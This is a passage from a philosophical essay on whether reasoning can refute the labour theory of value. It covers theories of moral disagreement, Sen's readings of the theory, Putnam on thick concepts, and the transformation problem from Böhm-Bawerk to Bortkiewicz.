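Most moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. In one of Stevenson's examples, a union wants higher wages and a company opposes them. They may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen, or about what the company can afford. If they came to agree on all of that and the company still refused to pay, the dispute would go on. If they came to want the same settlement, it would be over, even if they never agreed about the cost of living. Stevenson concluded that the attitudes are what make it a moral dispute. He did not think that facts were useless. In a summary of his "The Nature of Ethical Disagreement", Oxford University Press notes that settling disputed beliefs can help to resolve a conflict of attitudes, though complete agreement on the facts may not end it. (His employers may have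 found even this alarming. Yale denied him tenure after his book *Ethics and Language* (1944), apparently because he had concluded that reason may be unable to resolve some ethical disputes.)

Opposed attitudes don't seem to be enough for a moral disagreement, though. Two burglars who want the same necklace cannot both have it, but they may still agree about right and wrong. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that moral judgements are prescriptions, which guide action as commands do, and that they are also universal. A union official who says that this company ought to raise wages must say the same of any company in the same position, including one that he owns himself. On this account, the burglars' conflict over the necklace is not a moral disagreement, because neither is prescribing anything to burglars in general.

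Hare's theory gives reasoning a larger role than Ayer's does, because commands can follow logically from other commands and facts. "Return everything you stole" and "You stole this clock" together require "Return this clock". So one can show a person that his principle has consequences he won't accept. But in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) Hare conceded that argument cannot refute a fanatic who accepts all the consequences. For example, a man who condemns all income from property and would willingly give up his own savings has not contradicted himself.

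### Robbins and Friedman on ends and means

Economists took up the distinction between facts and values to mark the limits of their subject. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins wrote that propositions with "ought" differ in kind from propositions with "is". An observer can check whether the price of pork moves with supply and demand by asking people how much they would buy at each price, or by watching them shop, but these methods cannot show whether it is wrong to value pork.

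Robbins concluded that economics can compare means but cannot choose ends. A tariff on wheat is uneconomical if the aim is to satisfy consumers as fully as possible. If the aim is to secure the food supply in case of war, the same tariff is uneconomical only if there is a less costly way to do it. Analysis can often settle a disagreement about means, but he thought a disagreement about ends was "a case of thy blood or mine", or else of live and let live. He imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. He doubted that they could agree on the ethics of taking interest, a question close to the dispute over profit, but thought that all of them, except perhaps Lenin, might agree on the effects of regulating the discount rate.

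*Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) objects that this kind of analysis is less neutral than it appears. In the mill example, an economist who wants to say which method of spinning uses the least means must first decide what counts as a cost, and whether that includes the spinners' boredom. Means and ends are also often hard to tell apart. One socialist wants to abolish profit to make workers richer, while another would want to abolish it even if it didn't. Many people could not say which view they hold until someone showed them that they couldn't both abolish profit and make workers richer.

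The American economist Milton Friedman, in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), accepted the same separation but thought that values caused much less of the disagreement. For example, he wrote that supporters and opponents of the minimum wage both want everyone to earn a living wage, but supporters predict that the law will reduce poverty by raising pay, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by destroying jobs. He judged that most differences over economic policy among disinterested citizens in the West came from such conflicting predictions, and that economists could in principle remove them by predicting better. He thought that predictions about economies of scale, the savings from producing in bulk, explained much of why some people favour socialism and others private enterprise.

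Friedman acknowledged that evidence might overturn this empirical claim. He supported it with examples but no measurements, and he restricted it to disinterested citizens, which excludes most mill owners and most spinners. The claim may well be true of many people who argue about tariffs, but it is harder to believe of the singers of "Solidarity", whose complaint is not about economies of scale.

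### A dispute with the facts agreed

A Marxist and a critic could look at the accounts of Marx's cotton mill and agree on every hour worked, every price paid and the owner's profit of three shillings. The Marxist would still think this profit is unjust, and the critic wouldn't.

The Marxist and the critic could still be arguing about facts, because the accounts don't show how the owner came by the mill, what else the spinner could have done for a living, or what would happen to her job if the law forbade profit. If the Marxist thinks the owner's grandfather seized the land and the critic thinks he saved up to buy it, an old deed might end the dispute.

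If the Marxist and the critic settle these questions too and still disagree, they probably differ in principle. The Marxist thinks that those who supply the labour deserve the product, while the critic thinks that someone who puts up the money and waits to get it back deserves a return. Another visit to the mill would only give them one more fact to agree on, and each principle is consistent with all such facts.

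The philosophers above would describe what is left in different ways:

- Moore would presumably say that one of the two has a false belief about injustice, though no experiment can show which.
- Ayer would say that they have different feelings about the mill and nothing left to argue about.
- Stevenson would say that they disagree in attitude, because one of them wants the owner to keep the money and the other wants him to lose it.
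- Hare would say that they accept incompatible prescriptions for everyone in the owner's position.

A dispute about value may have a true answer even if observation cannot settle it. Moore thought that observation cannot settle such disputes, but that there is a truth about them. So even if someone shows that the accounts don't settle whether profit is unjust, the Marxist's opinion could still be false.

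People with different attitudes may not disagree at all if they have no dealings with each other. *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* criticises Stevenson's account and proposes that such people disagree only if some project they share gives at least one of them a reason to change their attitude. On this view, a Marxist and a hermit who approves of profit might differ without disagreeing. More usually, the two are citizens who have to live under the same property law, and they would have such a project.

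The Marxist and his critic can still argue. The critic can ask about a baby, or a man too ill to work, who supplies no labour and so, by the Marxist's principle, deserves nothing. The Marxist may well amend the principle, even though he has learned no new facts. Ayer would call this an argument about logic, because the critic has only shown that the principle conflicts with something else the Marxist cares about. That is a fair description, but it means that a large part of moral argument is about logic and facts, as Ayer allowed, and that people reach the point of "mere abuse" later than his account suggests.

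### If profit is theft

The main objection to non-cognitivism comes from logic. *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2016) traces it to 1960, when the British philosopher Peter Geach first made it. Geach developed it in *Assertion* (1965). Philosophers call it the Frege-Geach problem because Geach credited the German logician Gottlob Frege with the underlying point, that a thought has the same content whether a person puts it forward as true or merely considers it.

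Consider this argument, taking "theft" to mean simply "wrongful taking":

1. If profit is theft, it should be returned.
2. Profit is theft.
3. So profit should be returned.

A mill owner can accept line 1 while believing that his profits are honest. He may even rely on it, reasoning that profit should not be returned and therefore is not theft. So accepting line 1 does not require a hostile attitude to profit.

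This is a difficulty for emotivists. If "Profit is theft" in line 2 means something like "Profit!!", it can't mean the same thing in line 1, because "If profit!!, it should be returned" makes no sense. An emotivist could say that the words change their meaning after "if", but then the argument would fail, just as the argument about workers creating all the value fails when "value" changes its meaning halfway. The argument about theft is clearly valid, since anybody who accepts lines 1 and 2 and denies line 3 has made a mistake. So "Profit is theft" must have the same meaning in both places, and that meaning can't be a condemnation of profit, because line 1 doesn't condemn anything.

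Geach's own example was an argument about tormenting a cat. If it is bad to do something, it is also bad to make your little brother do it. Tormenting the cat is bad. So it is bad to make your little brother torment the cat. "Bad" has to mean the same thing all four times for the conclusion to follow, but someone who states only the first premise isn't condemning anything.

Geach accepted that a person who calls something bad condemns it. *Meaning and Deeds*, which defends the kind of theory he was attacking, notes that all sides agree that calling a thing good commends it. They disagree about whether commending is part of what the word means. Geach thought it was merely something people do by asserting an ordinary proposition, as one can insult a cook by stating that the soup is cold.

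Hare already had part of an answer, since he had shown that commands can serve as premises. Geach credited him for trying but thought no logic of commands was likely to explain the argument about the cat. In 1970 Hare replied that "if" cancels the force of ordinary statements too. Someone who says "If it is raining, the match is off" has not stated that it is raining, but nobody concludes that "It is raining" isn't normally a statement. He argued that we understand the whole sentence because we know what a person who accepts it may go on to infer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* calls this "Hare's Way Out". But for statements about rain, we can also say that the inference is safe because it never leads from truths to a falsehood. Non-cognitivists need something to put in place of truth to explain why inferences from value statements are safe.

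Simon Blackburn proposed in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that a moral conditional expresses an attitude towards combinations of attitudes. On this account, to accept line 1 is to disapprove of condemning profit as theft without also favouring its return. The mill owner can disapprove of that combination without condemning profit. A man who accepts lines 1 and 2 but not line 3 has the combination he disapproves of. Critics such as Crispin Wright replied that this fault is not a logical one. Someone who disapproves of breaking promises and then breaks one is a hypocrite, but he has made no error in logic. Blackburn later revised the account.

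Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), had a more systematic idea. He treated each opinion as ruling out certain combinations of a complete description of the world and a complete set of norms. Keep the facts about the mill fixed, and there are four kinds of norms to consider:

| Is profit theft? | Should it be returned? | Which line rules this out? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
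| Yes | No | Line 1 |
| No | Yes | Line 2 |
| No | No | Line 2 |

Someone who accepts both lines can accept only the top row, where profit should be returned, so the argument is valid. The mill owner, who accepts only line 1, can still accept any of three rows. The method also works for arguments that mix facts with values, because each combination contains both.

But what state of mind is someone in when they rule out a row? Mark Schroeder pressed this question in *Being For* (2008), building on work by Nicholas Unwin. Suppose that Anna thinks that taking profit is wrong, and that this consists in her disapproving of it. There are three places to put "not" in the sentence about what she thinks, and only two in the sentence about what she disapproves of:

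| Opinion | Attitude |
|---|---|
| Anna does not think that taking profit is wrong. | Anna does not disapprove of taking profit. |
| Anna thinks that taking profit is not wrong. | ? |
| Anna thinks that not taking profit is wrong. | Anna disapproves of not taking profit. |

In the dispute over the mill, the missing attitude is the critic's. It can't be a mere absence of disapproval, because people who have never thought about profit don't disapprove of it either. Nor can it be disapproval of owners who take no profit, because the critic doesn't disapprove of them. A non-cognitivist can say that he tolerates profit, and count tolerance as a separate attitude, but must then explain why it is inconsistent to disapprove of a thing and tolerate it. The belief that the mill is open and the belief that it is not open conflict because of what they are about, since the mill cannot be both. Disapproval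 and tolerance are both about taking profit, so their conflict must come from the attitudes themselves, and simply saying that they conflict assumes what needs explaining. Gibbard was willing to take disagreement between states of mind as basic, but Schroeder thought that this left the hard part unexplained.

Schroeder worked out his own repair, using a single attitude he called "being for". To think that taking profit is wrong is to be for blaming people for it, and to think that it is not wrong is to be for not blaming them. Nobody can both blame and not blame, so the two opinions conflict in the same way as the beliefs about the mill. But to handle sentences that combine facts and values, he also had to treat ordinary factual beliefs as cases of being for. This made the theory very complicated, which he regarded as a strong reason to reject it.

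Logic applies to moral opinions whether or not any of these repairs works, even if someone thinks that such opinions are only feelings and so beyond its reach. If none of the repairs works, "Profit is unjust" is probably true or false like other statements. If one does work, moral opinions can conflict logically even though they are attitudes, and a person who accepts lines 1 and 2 but denies line 3 has to change at least one of those positions. But logic doesn't supply line 2, which is a moral premise, and Hume would have asked where it came from.

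### Mackie's error theory

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie had no trouble with conditionals, because he thought moral statements are factual in form. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) he argued that they are all false. He thought a person who calls profit unjust means that something about it requires people to stop it, whatever they want, and that no such requirements exist. Mackie treated "Profit is unjust" much as most people now treat "She is a witch", as a description that is false of everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that non-cognitivists agree with him that there are no moral facts but deny that this makes moral statements false, because they don't think such statements are attempts to describe moral facts.

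One of Mackie's arguments was that moral codes differ greatly between societies, in ways that suggest people approve of the life they already lead. Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no fact to find, since people have also disagreed about the shape of the earth, but Mackie thought that scientific disagreements come from guesswork on thin evidence and that moral ones mostly don't. His other argument was that a property that by its nature required us to act in some way would be unlike anything else we know of, and that we would need a special faculty to detect it.

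That second argument may also rule out the requirements of reasoning. Like moral statements, "You ought to give up beliefs that contradict one another" seems to apply to people regardless of what they want. If no statement of that kind is ever true, then even if the labour theory is inconsistent, nobody ought to give it up for that reason unless consistency serves some purpose of theirs. Mackie could limit his theory to morality, but he would then have to explain why the requirements of reasoning are less strange than those of justice.

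If Mackie is right, reasoning can refute the moral claim about profit after all, and without any economics. "Profit is unjust" would be false, but only because nothing is unjust, just as nobody is a witch. "The owner is entitled to his profit" and "It would be wrong to confiscate the mill" would be false on the same grounds, so this would not be a victory for the critic.

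## The view that the labour theory mixes description and evaluation

People who argue about whether anyone can refute the labour theory often have different parts of it in mind. The Indian economist Amartya Sen tried to separate the parts in "On the Labour Theory of Value: Some Methodological Issues" (1978). He distinguished a predictive, a descriptive and a normative reading, and a person can accept one of them without the others. For Marx's cotton mill they come out roughly like this:

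| Reading | A claim about the mill | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Yarn that takes twice the labour sells for about twice the price. | Prices that don't follow labour values |
| Descriptive | The spinner works twelve hours, and the goods she lives on took six hours to make. | Wrong figures, or a good reason to describe the mill some other way |
| Normative | The owner's three shillings should go to the spinner. | A better argument about what the two of them deserve |

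Cogliano writes in *Prediction and Description in Marxian Value Theory* that both supporters and critics have usually treated the labour theory as predictive. He adds that Sen saw predictive uses for it apart from prices, in the study of class and exploitation. For example, a Marxist might predict that strikes become more common when surplus value grows, and strike records could prove him wrong regardless of what happened to prices.

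A labour theorist who could calculate every price from hours of labour would still have to show that the hours caused the prices. Sen (2016), in *Sraffa, Wittgenstein y Gramsci*, an essay he first published in English in 2003, separates two senses of "determine", to calculate something and to cause it. For example, you can work out the temperature of a room from the height of the mercury in a thermometer, but the mercury doesn't heat the room. Piero Sraffa, an Italian economist at Cambridge, had shown in 1960 that anyone who knows every industry's inputs and outputs, and the rate of profit, can calculate all the prices without knowing anything about demand. Some of his admirers concluded that demand does not affect prices. Sen thinks they confused calculation with causation, because Sraffa took the quantities as fixed, so his result doesn't cover what would happen if demand changed.

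The normative reading is easiest to see where somebody tried to put it into practice. In 1832 the reformer and former mill owner Robert Owen opened an exchange in London where people brought goods and received notes for the hours of labour in them. Owen did not claim that shops already priced things this way, so pointing to shop prices would not have refuted him. By most accounts, customers took whatever was cheaper than in the shops, and the exchange filled up with things nobody wanted. It closed in 1834. This failure is evidence against labour notes as a way to run a market, but somebody could still believe that an hour of one person's work deserves an hour of another's, and look for a better way to arrange it.

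### Describing by selecting

Sen took the descriptive reading largely from the British Marxist economist Maurice Dobb, who in Sen's words saw in the theory "a description of production that is focused on human beings". Nobody wants a complete account of one day's spinning, which would include even the dampness of the air and the colour of the mill door. Any description of the mill has to leave out nearly everything, and Sen argued, most fully in "Description as Choice" (1980), that choosing what to include according to what matters does not make a description false.

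It is true that Hillary and Tenzing climbed Everest in 1953, although this leaves out the several hundred porters who carried the expedition's supplies. A historian of Himalayan labour might complain about the omission, perhaps rightly, but she wouldn't deny that the two men climbed the mountain. It would be false, though, to say that they climbed it without help.

The labour description has the same limit. It can be true that the spinner worked twelve hours to make this yarn, but "Only the spinner's work made this yarn" is false if it means that the cotton and the spindle contributed nothing, since without either there would be no yarn. Marx insisted in his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875) that nature is as much a source of useful things as labour is. So a Marxist who singles out labour needs a reason other than the claim that nothing else was necessary.

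Sen's reason is that people take part in production personally when they work, whereas a spindle gives up nothing. Prices don't measure this personal involvement, since two firms with the same sales may employ fifty people and five thousand. An economist of Marshall's school could answer that waiting is personal too, because savers go without things they would have liked. That seems fair, though Dobb might have replied that a rich man can save a good deal without noticing. They would then be arguing about which sacrifices matter, and could do so while agreeing about everything that happened at the mill.

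The choice of description still isn't arbitrary, because some descriptions serve a given purpose better than others. If you want to know why the spinners are exhausted, their hours will help you more than the price of yarn. If you want to know why cotton became so expensive in Lancashire in the early 1860s, it will help more to know that the American Civil War had cut off most of the supply.

Sen treats the rival utility theory the same way. Smith and Ricardo had asked why gold exchanges for so much when water, which is far more useful, exchanges for so little. One answer is that water is plentiful, so an extra bucket adds little to anyone's satisfaction. Another is that gold takes far more labour to get. Sen regards both answers as ways of making sense of the same prices, not as accounts of how the prices came about. Both can be true, so on this reading the labour theory and the utility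 theory need not contradict each other.

The descriptive reading is hard to refute partly because it is a weaker claim. Marshall never denied that spinners work long hours, so if the labour theory means only that, he believed it too. But the reading still has factual content that could be wrong. If the goods the spinner lives on took nine hours to make, the figure of six is wrong, and so is any statement about surplus value that relies on it.

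People who accept the descriptive reading can still be interested in prices. In a passage from the 1978 paper that Rakesh Bhandari (2002) quoted on an economists' mailing list, Sen wrote that if value is "of descriptive interest", people may want to know how it relates to prices even when it is a poor tool for calculating them. Similarly, people ask how far income varies with height without intending to calculate anyone's salary from their height. Showing that economists can calculate prices without labour values is therefore an argument against using labour values for that purpose, but not against the descriptive reading.

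### Robinson on metaphysics

Joan Robinson, a Cambridge economist who admired much else in Marx, called his argument about value metaphysical in *Economic Philosophy* (1962), meaning that no observation could ever count against it. She concluded that value was only a word. But she thought metaphysical statements could still be useful. "All men are equal" can't be tested either, she pointed out, but it expresses a protest against privilege by birth, and ideas like that can suggest testable hypotheses. She also accused economists who relied on utility of circular reasoning. They said that utility makes people want to buy a good, and their evidence that a good had utility was that people bought it.

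Robinson's charge fails against the exact version of the price claim, because Ricardo's example of two employers shows that that version conflicts with equal profit rates, which people can check. The charge works much better against someone who accepts the prices of £2,310 and £2,200 but says the two products still have the same value, from which their prices depart. If he sets no limit on how far prices may depart from value, "labour determines value" is true by his definition of value as labour time, and Robinson is right that he has told us nothing about the economy.

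Sen replies that Robinson relied on too narrow a rule about meaning, the positivist one that had already caused trouble for Ayer. He prefers Dobb's view that "exploitation" is a factual description of a relationship between people, like the French historian Marc Bloch's remark that feudal lords lived off the labour of others. But this example may not support Sen's point, because Bloch's remark is testable. If the estate records showed that the lords had done their own ploughing, he would have been wrong. Dobb's defence seems to succeed because the description meets Robinson's standard, and it gives no reason to drop that standard.

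### Why labour takes the form of value

Other Marxists have gone further than Sen and denied that the theory was about the size of prices. The best-known version is *The Value Theory of Labour* (Elson, 2023), a 1979 essay by the British economist Diane Elson that has since been republished online. It starts with the belief, common among activists, that the theory is a proof of exploitation. Elson quotes three economists, Armstrong, Glyn and Harrison, who held that surplus labour is a trivial idea unless labour is the source of all value. Feudalism is a difficult case for them because a serf who spent three days a week in his lord's fields was plainly working for someone else, whether or not anybody sold the crop.

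Elson herself thinks Marx was trying to explain why labour takes the form it does under capitalism, so she calls his theory a "value theory of labour". Marx wrote in a letter of 1868 that every society has to divide its working time among different jobs, and that only the way of doing it changes. In a monastery, the abbot tells one monk to bake and another to dig. A spinner in Lancashire, where nobody gave such orders, found out that there were too many spinners when the yarn stopped selling and the mill went on short time. Her work counted for other people only once somebody had bought the product, and then it counted as a quantity of labour in general, interchangeable with baking or digging, which Marx called abstract labour. He thought it gave people the illusion that value is a property of the yarn, like its weight, when it is really a relation between the people who work.

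In *Value, Social Capabilities, Alienation And The Trouble with Socialism*, Khan (2001) separates a quantitative labour theory, meant to explain prices, from a qualitative one, about why goods have this kind of value at all. He thinks Marxists can safely stop trying to derive prices from values, though he admits that this is controversial, but that they would lose almost everything else in Marx if they gave up the qualitative theory. The Marxist writer Peter Green complained in 1978 that economists arguing over equations stripped the theory of its "qualitative and revolutionary dimension".

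Price data cannot refute Elson's reading, since it makes no claim about what goods cost. Whether that counts as an evasion depends partly on what Marx meant. He wrote at length about prices, including in much of the third volume of *Capital*, so it is hard to believe that he didn't care how they were set. But whether Elson is right about Marx doesn't settle whether the theory is good.

A good theory has to rule something out. Her reading seems to have historical implications, for instance that people treat different kinds of work as interchangeable far more where goods are made for sale. Evidence that medieval monks routinely measured baking and digging in a common unit of labour would count against it, but someone has to check the historical record. The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1979), in *The Value Controversy and Social Research*, remarked that people arguing about the labour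 theory rarely asked what it implied for concrete research. His remark applies especially to the qualitative readings, which no longer allow the obvious test and need another.

Khan illustrates his own version with an imagined firm that hands its entire surplus to the workers but keeps the managers, who still decide everything. Exploitation in Marx's technical sense has ended, but Khan says that exploitation may continue because some people still dominate others at work. This claim differs from Marx's, but I don't think it is empty, because a cooperative whose members elected their managers would presumably pass his test, while many ordinary firms would fail it. However, his version no longer measures exploitation numerically. He also says that the qualitative theory implies a moral critique of capitalism, under which workers can't develop as free and creative people. That critique needs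 a premise about how people ought to be able to live, which he takes from Aristotle's ethics and not from the theory of value.

### Myrdal on hidden valuations

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal suspected that value theory had contained such premises all along. In *The Political Element in the Development of Economic Theory* (1930), he traced the classical labour theory back to the doctrine of natural law, and especially to John Locke, who held that a man owns his labour and so comes to own what he mixes it with. If Myrdal was right, economists who called labour the real source of value were using a phrase that had once been about entitlement. Readers could easily take it as a claim about who deserved what, even when the economists meant only to explain exchange.

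This would explain why people move so easily from "workers create all the value" to "the value is theirs by right", but it wouldn't refute either statement. Locke might have been right about property, and a theory that grew out of a moral one can still predict prices. People can also use the theory without the moral judgment. Ricardo did, and he thought profit was fair compensation to an employer for waiting.

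Myrdal applied his argument to marginal utility theory as well, so it also challenges some of Marx's critics. He thought that economists who described markets as satisfying people's wants had absorbed the utilitarian belief that wants ought to be satisfied as fully as possible, and that many of them then recommended free markets as though the recommendation were a finding.

When Myrdal wrote the book, he hoped that economists could remove the valuations and keep a sound body of neutral theory. He later called that hope naive. He decided that the questions economists ask already depend on what they care about, and that the honest course is to state one's valuations at the start. That advice is useful for anyone who adopts Sen's descriptive reading. If a writer says he measures the mill in hours because he cares about people's effort, a reader who cares more about cheap cloth can object to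 that choice without claiming that the hours are wrong.

### "Cruel" and "exploited"

Myrdal's advice assumes that a person can state the facts and the valuations separately. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that this is always possible. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he accepted that distinguishing facts from values is often useful, but denied that every statement can be classed as one or the other. Putnam admired Sen. Martins (2012) recounts in *Sen, Sraffa and the revival of classical political economy* that Putnam thought Sen was returning economics to the tradition of Smith and Marx, who had studied prices and human well-being together.

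Putnam's best evidence was the words that philosophers call thick, such as "cruel", "rude" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate. Thin words, such as "good" and "wrong", approve or condemn but tell you little about the thing itself. If a mother asks what her son's teacher is like and you answer that he is very cruel, you have criticised him without needing to add that he is a bad teacher. Yet a historian can write that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion, and there the word helps to explain an event. "Exploited" works in the same way. "The fruit pickers walked out because the gangmaster was exploiting them" gives the cause of the walkout and also condemns the gangmaster.

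Hare and others thought that such words can be separated into a description and an attitude. On their account, "cruel" might mean "causing deep suffering" plus disapproval, and evidence bears only on the suffering. Putnam replied with cases where this translation fails. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not cruel. Someone who deliberately debauches a gifted young person to waste their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Putnam concluded that nobody could work out which new cases to call cruel without some grasp of what is bad about cruelty.

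One failed translation doesn't show that they all fail, and the splitters have a better one. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggested in 2009 that a thick word may mean that something is wrong because it has some feature of a general kind, without specifying which one. "Exploitative" might then mean "wrong because one side takes a certain sort of advantage of the other's weakness". This separates the description from the verdict, but to apply the word to the gangmaster you would still have to decide which sorts of advantage it is wrong to take, and that is most of Putnam's point.

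Marx's technical term "exploitation" is not thick, since anyone who knows how many hours a worker works and how many hours it took to make the goods her wages buy can apply it. A well-paid solicitor who works fifty hours a week for a salary that buys goods that took forty hours to make is exploited in this sense, though few people would say so. A widow who pays a loan shark 200 per cent interest is not, because she has sold him no labour, though most people would say that she was exploited.

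Thick claims can still be refuted. If the gangmaster paid the full rate, charged nothing for the lorry and let anyone leave who wanted to, then he probably didn't exploit the pickers, and anyone who still says he did is mistaken about the world. If description and evaluation really are entangled, a condemnation is easier to attack with facts.

A person can also refuse to use a thick word at all. When a barrister asked Oscar Wilde in court whether a certain story was blasphemous, Wilde said that the word was not one of his. An economist might say the same about "exploited" without denying anything about the hours or the wages. To change her mind, a Marxist would have to persuade her that she was missing something by not using the word.

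Putnam also argued that science itself relies on values. When scientists choose between theories that fit the same data, they prefer the simpler or more coherent one, and he counted simplicity and coherence as values. If so, a person relies on a value when he refuses to save the labour theory by inventing a different profit rate for every trade. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the refusal is a matter of taste, or that we can learn anything about who deserves the three shillings from the values of a good theorist.

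### Judgements that depend on the facts

Even a condemnation with no thick words in it may depend on its holder's factual beliefs. In an earlier paper, "The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgements" (1967), Sen called a value judgement basic if the person who holds it would keep it whatever the facts turned out to be, and non-basic if some facts would lead them to give it up. The same judgement can be basic for one person and non-basic for another.

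A shop steward might say that profit is unjust because only labour produces. A critic points out that a new machine has doubled the yarn made per hour although the spinners work no harder. If the steward accepts this and stops calling profit unjust, his judgement was non-basic, because it depended on a factual belief. The critic changed the judgement without deriving an "ought" from an "is", since the steward had supplied the moral premise. This holds whether his judgement was a belief or an attitude. Hume's man lost his desire for the fruit in much the same way, when he learned that he was wrong about its taste.

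More probably, the steward says that profit is still unjust because the owner didn't build the machine. He has now dropped his original reason, and his judgement seems to depend on the owner having contributed nothing. So the critic asks about an owner who spent ten years building the machine himself. If the steward would let that man keep his profit, then "profit is unjust" is non-basic for him. He may hold a more careful underlying principle, such as "Nobody should be paid for contributing nothing", and that one may be basic. But it condemns the actual mill owner only if he contributed nothing.

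The steward might also say that he would condemn profit in every case the critic can think of. This position is consistent, and it is the one Robbins's "thy blood or mine" fits best. But if he would condemn profit even where machines and owners did most of the work, then "because only labour produces" was never his reason, and he can't go on using it to persuade other people.

Sen argued that we can show that a judgement is non-basic, but never that it is basic. If the steward would give up his judgement in even one case, it depends on the facts. But if he keeps it through fifty cases, he might still give it up in the fifty-first, and someone could always invent another. His own word doesn't settle the question either, because people are often wrong about what would change their minds. So when someone says that facts have nothing to do with his view of profit, a critic need not take this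 as final. She can ask about another case, though after fifty she may reasonably stop.

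## Whether the theory's account of prices contradicts itself

People who read the labour theory as a description of work can ignore arguments about how prices form. But Marx also made claims about prices, and since the 1890s critics have argued that these claims contradict one another. If the critics are right, reasoning alone can refute his account of prices, at least as he stated it.

### Böhm-Bawerk's charge

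An economy with two industries is enough to show the difficulty. In one year:

- The iron industry uses 3 units of iron and 3 hours of work to make 6 units of iron.
- The corn industry uses 3 units of iron and 15 hours of work to make 18 units of corn.

Employers pay wages in advance, at half a unit of corn an hour. The two industries use up as much iron as they make, so the year's net product is 18 units of corn. Workers receive 9 units as wages, and the owners keep the other 9.

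The 6 units of iron contain 3 hours of new work plus the labour in the 3 units of iron used up. So 3 units of iron must contain 3 hours, and each unit has a labour value of 1. The 18 units of corn contain 15 hours of new work plus 3 hours from the iron, so a unit of corn also has a labour value of 1.

In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx assumed that goods sell at their labour values. If one unit of money stands for one hour of labour, the iron owners spend 3 on iron and 1.5 on wages and sell their product for 6, a profit of 33 per cent. The corn owners spend 3 on iron and 7.5 on wages and sell for 18, a profit of 71 per cent. The corn owners' rate is higher because, in Marx's theory, only new labour yields surplus value, and they spend a larger share of their money on wages.

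Owners who can move their money will shift it from iron to corn, which makes iron more expensive and corn cheaper, until both industries earn the same rate of profit. But then a unit of iron exchanges for more than a unit of corn, although each contains one hour of labour. The same problem arose with Ricardo's two employers, though the cause there was a longer wait rather than a larger outlay on materials.

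The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk argued in 1884, when only the first volume of *Capital* was in print, that products could not exchange in proportion to labour if profit rates were equal. Friedrich Engels, who was editing the manuscripts Marx had left at his death in 1883, announced that they contained the answer and challenged other economists to find it before he published it. In the third volume, published in 1894, Marx said that profit rates do become equal, and that goods sell at their prices of production, the prices at which every industry earns the same rate of profit. Some goods therefore sell permanently above their labour values and others below. Böhm-Bawerk considered this a confession rather than a solution, and wrote in *Karl Marx and the Close of His System* (1896) that "Marx's third volume contradicts the first."

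The usual reply is that the first volume was a first approximation. The Austrian Marxist Rudolf Hilferding made this reply in 1904, in an essay that the American economist Paul Sweezy later reprinted with Böhm-Bawerk's in *Karl Marx and the Close of His System* (1949). Hilferding called exchange at labour values a "theoretical starting point" for the analysis of capitalism. (He also thought that goods had actually exchanged at these values when craftsmen owned their own tools, but that is a historical claim and would not help the theory explain prices in modern industry.) Similarly, physics teachers say that a hammer and a feather fall at the same speed if air is ignored, and nobody accuses them of contradiction when they include air resistance in a later lesson. Marx had also drafted most of the third volume before he published the first, so he can hardly have discovered the problem afterwards.

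This reply is good as far as it goes, but Böhm-Bawerk answered that Marx had argued for exchange at labour values, not simply assumed it. Marx's argument rests on the claim that when corn exchanges for iron, the two must contain equal amounts of something. If that argument works at all, it works for every regular exchange, so it leaves no room for approximation. But by Marx's own account, one hour's iron can regularly exchange for more than one hour's corn, and in that case the argument's conclusion is false. So the third volume does contradict an argument in the first. As with any contradiction, though, people can choose which claim to give up, and a defender can drop the argument about corn and iron and keep the approximation.

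A defender of the theory must still explain in what sense labour values govern prices that differ from them. Marx said that a good's price falls when less labour is needed to make it. Böhm-Bawerk answered that this makes labour only one influence on prices, which every economist accepted. Marx also said that the differences between prices and labour values cancel out, so that the total price of all goods equals their total labour value. Böhm-Bawerk compared this to answering a question about how far ahead the winner of a race finished by giving the combined time of all the runners. He said the same method could prove that elephants and mayflies live equally long, since elephants exceed the average lifespan by as much as mayflies fall short of it.

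His mockery is fair if Marx claimed only that total price equals total value, because anyone can make the total price of a country's goods equal any number by choosing a suitable unit of money. But Marx also claimed that total profit equals total surplus value. The choice of unit can guarantee only one of these equalities, so the claim that both hold could be false.

### Marx's correction and Bortkiewicz's

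Marx gets from labour values to prices of production by pooling all surplus value and dividing it among industries in proportion to their costs. In the iron and corn economy, the owners lay out 15 in total and gain surplus value of 9, which is a profit rate of 60 per cent. Each industry then adds 60 per cent to its costs, so iron, with costs of 4.5, sells for 7.2, and corn, with costs of 10.5, sells for 16.8. The total price is still 24 and total profit is still 9. If this were right, Marx would have answered Böhm-Bawerk, because surplus value would determine the profit rate and the profit rate would determine prices.

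Iron now sells for 1.2 a unit, so whoever buys it has to pay 1.2, but the costs of both industries still include it at 1. Corn, which the workers eat, now costs about 0.93. At these prices the iron industry has costs of 5 and earns 44 per cent, while the corn industry has costs of 10.6 and earns 58 per cent, so the rates of profit that Marx set out to make equal are still unequal. He noticed the problem and warned that treating the cost of a product as the labour value of its inputs can lead to error, but he said that his analysis did not need to go into it.

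Neither Böhm-Bawerk nor Hilferding examined the calculation. As Sweezy remarks in his introduction, one thought the whole operation pointless and the other seems never to have doubted it. The statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, who taught in Berlin, put it right in 1907, building on work by the Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranowsky. Bortkiewicz priced inputs and outputs alike and solved for everything at once. For the iron and corn economy, let *p* be the price of iron, *q* the price of corn and *r* the rate of profit:

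- iron: 6*p* = (1 + *r*)(3*p* + 1.5*q*)
- corn: 18*q* = (1 + *r*)(3*p* + 7.5*q*)

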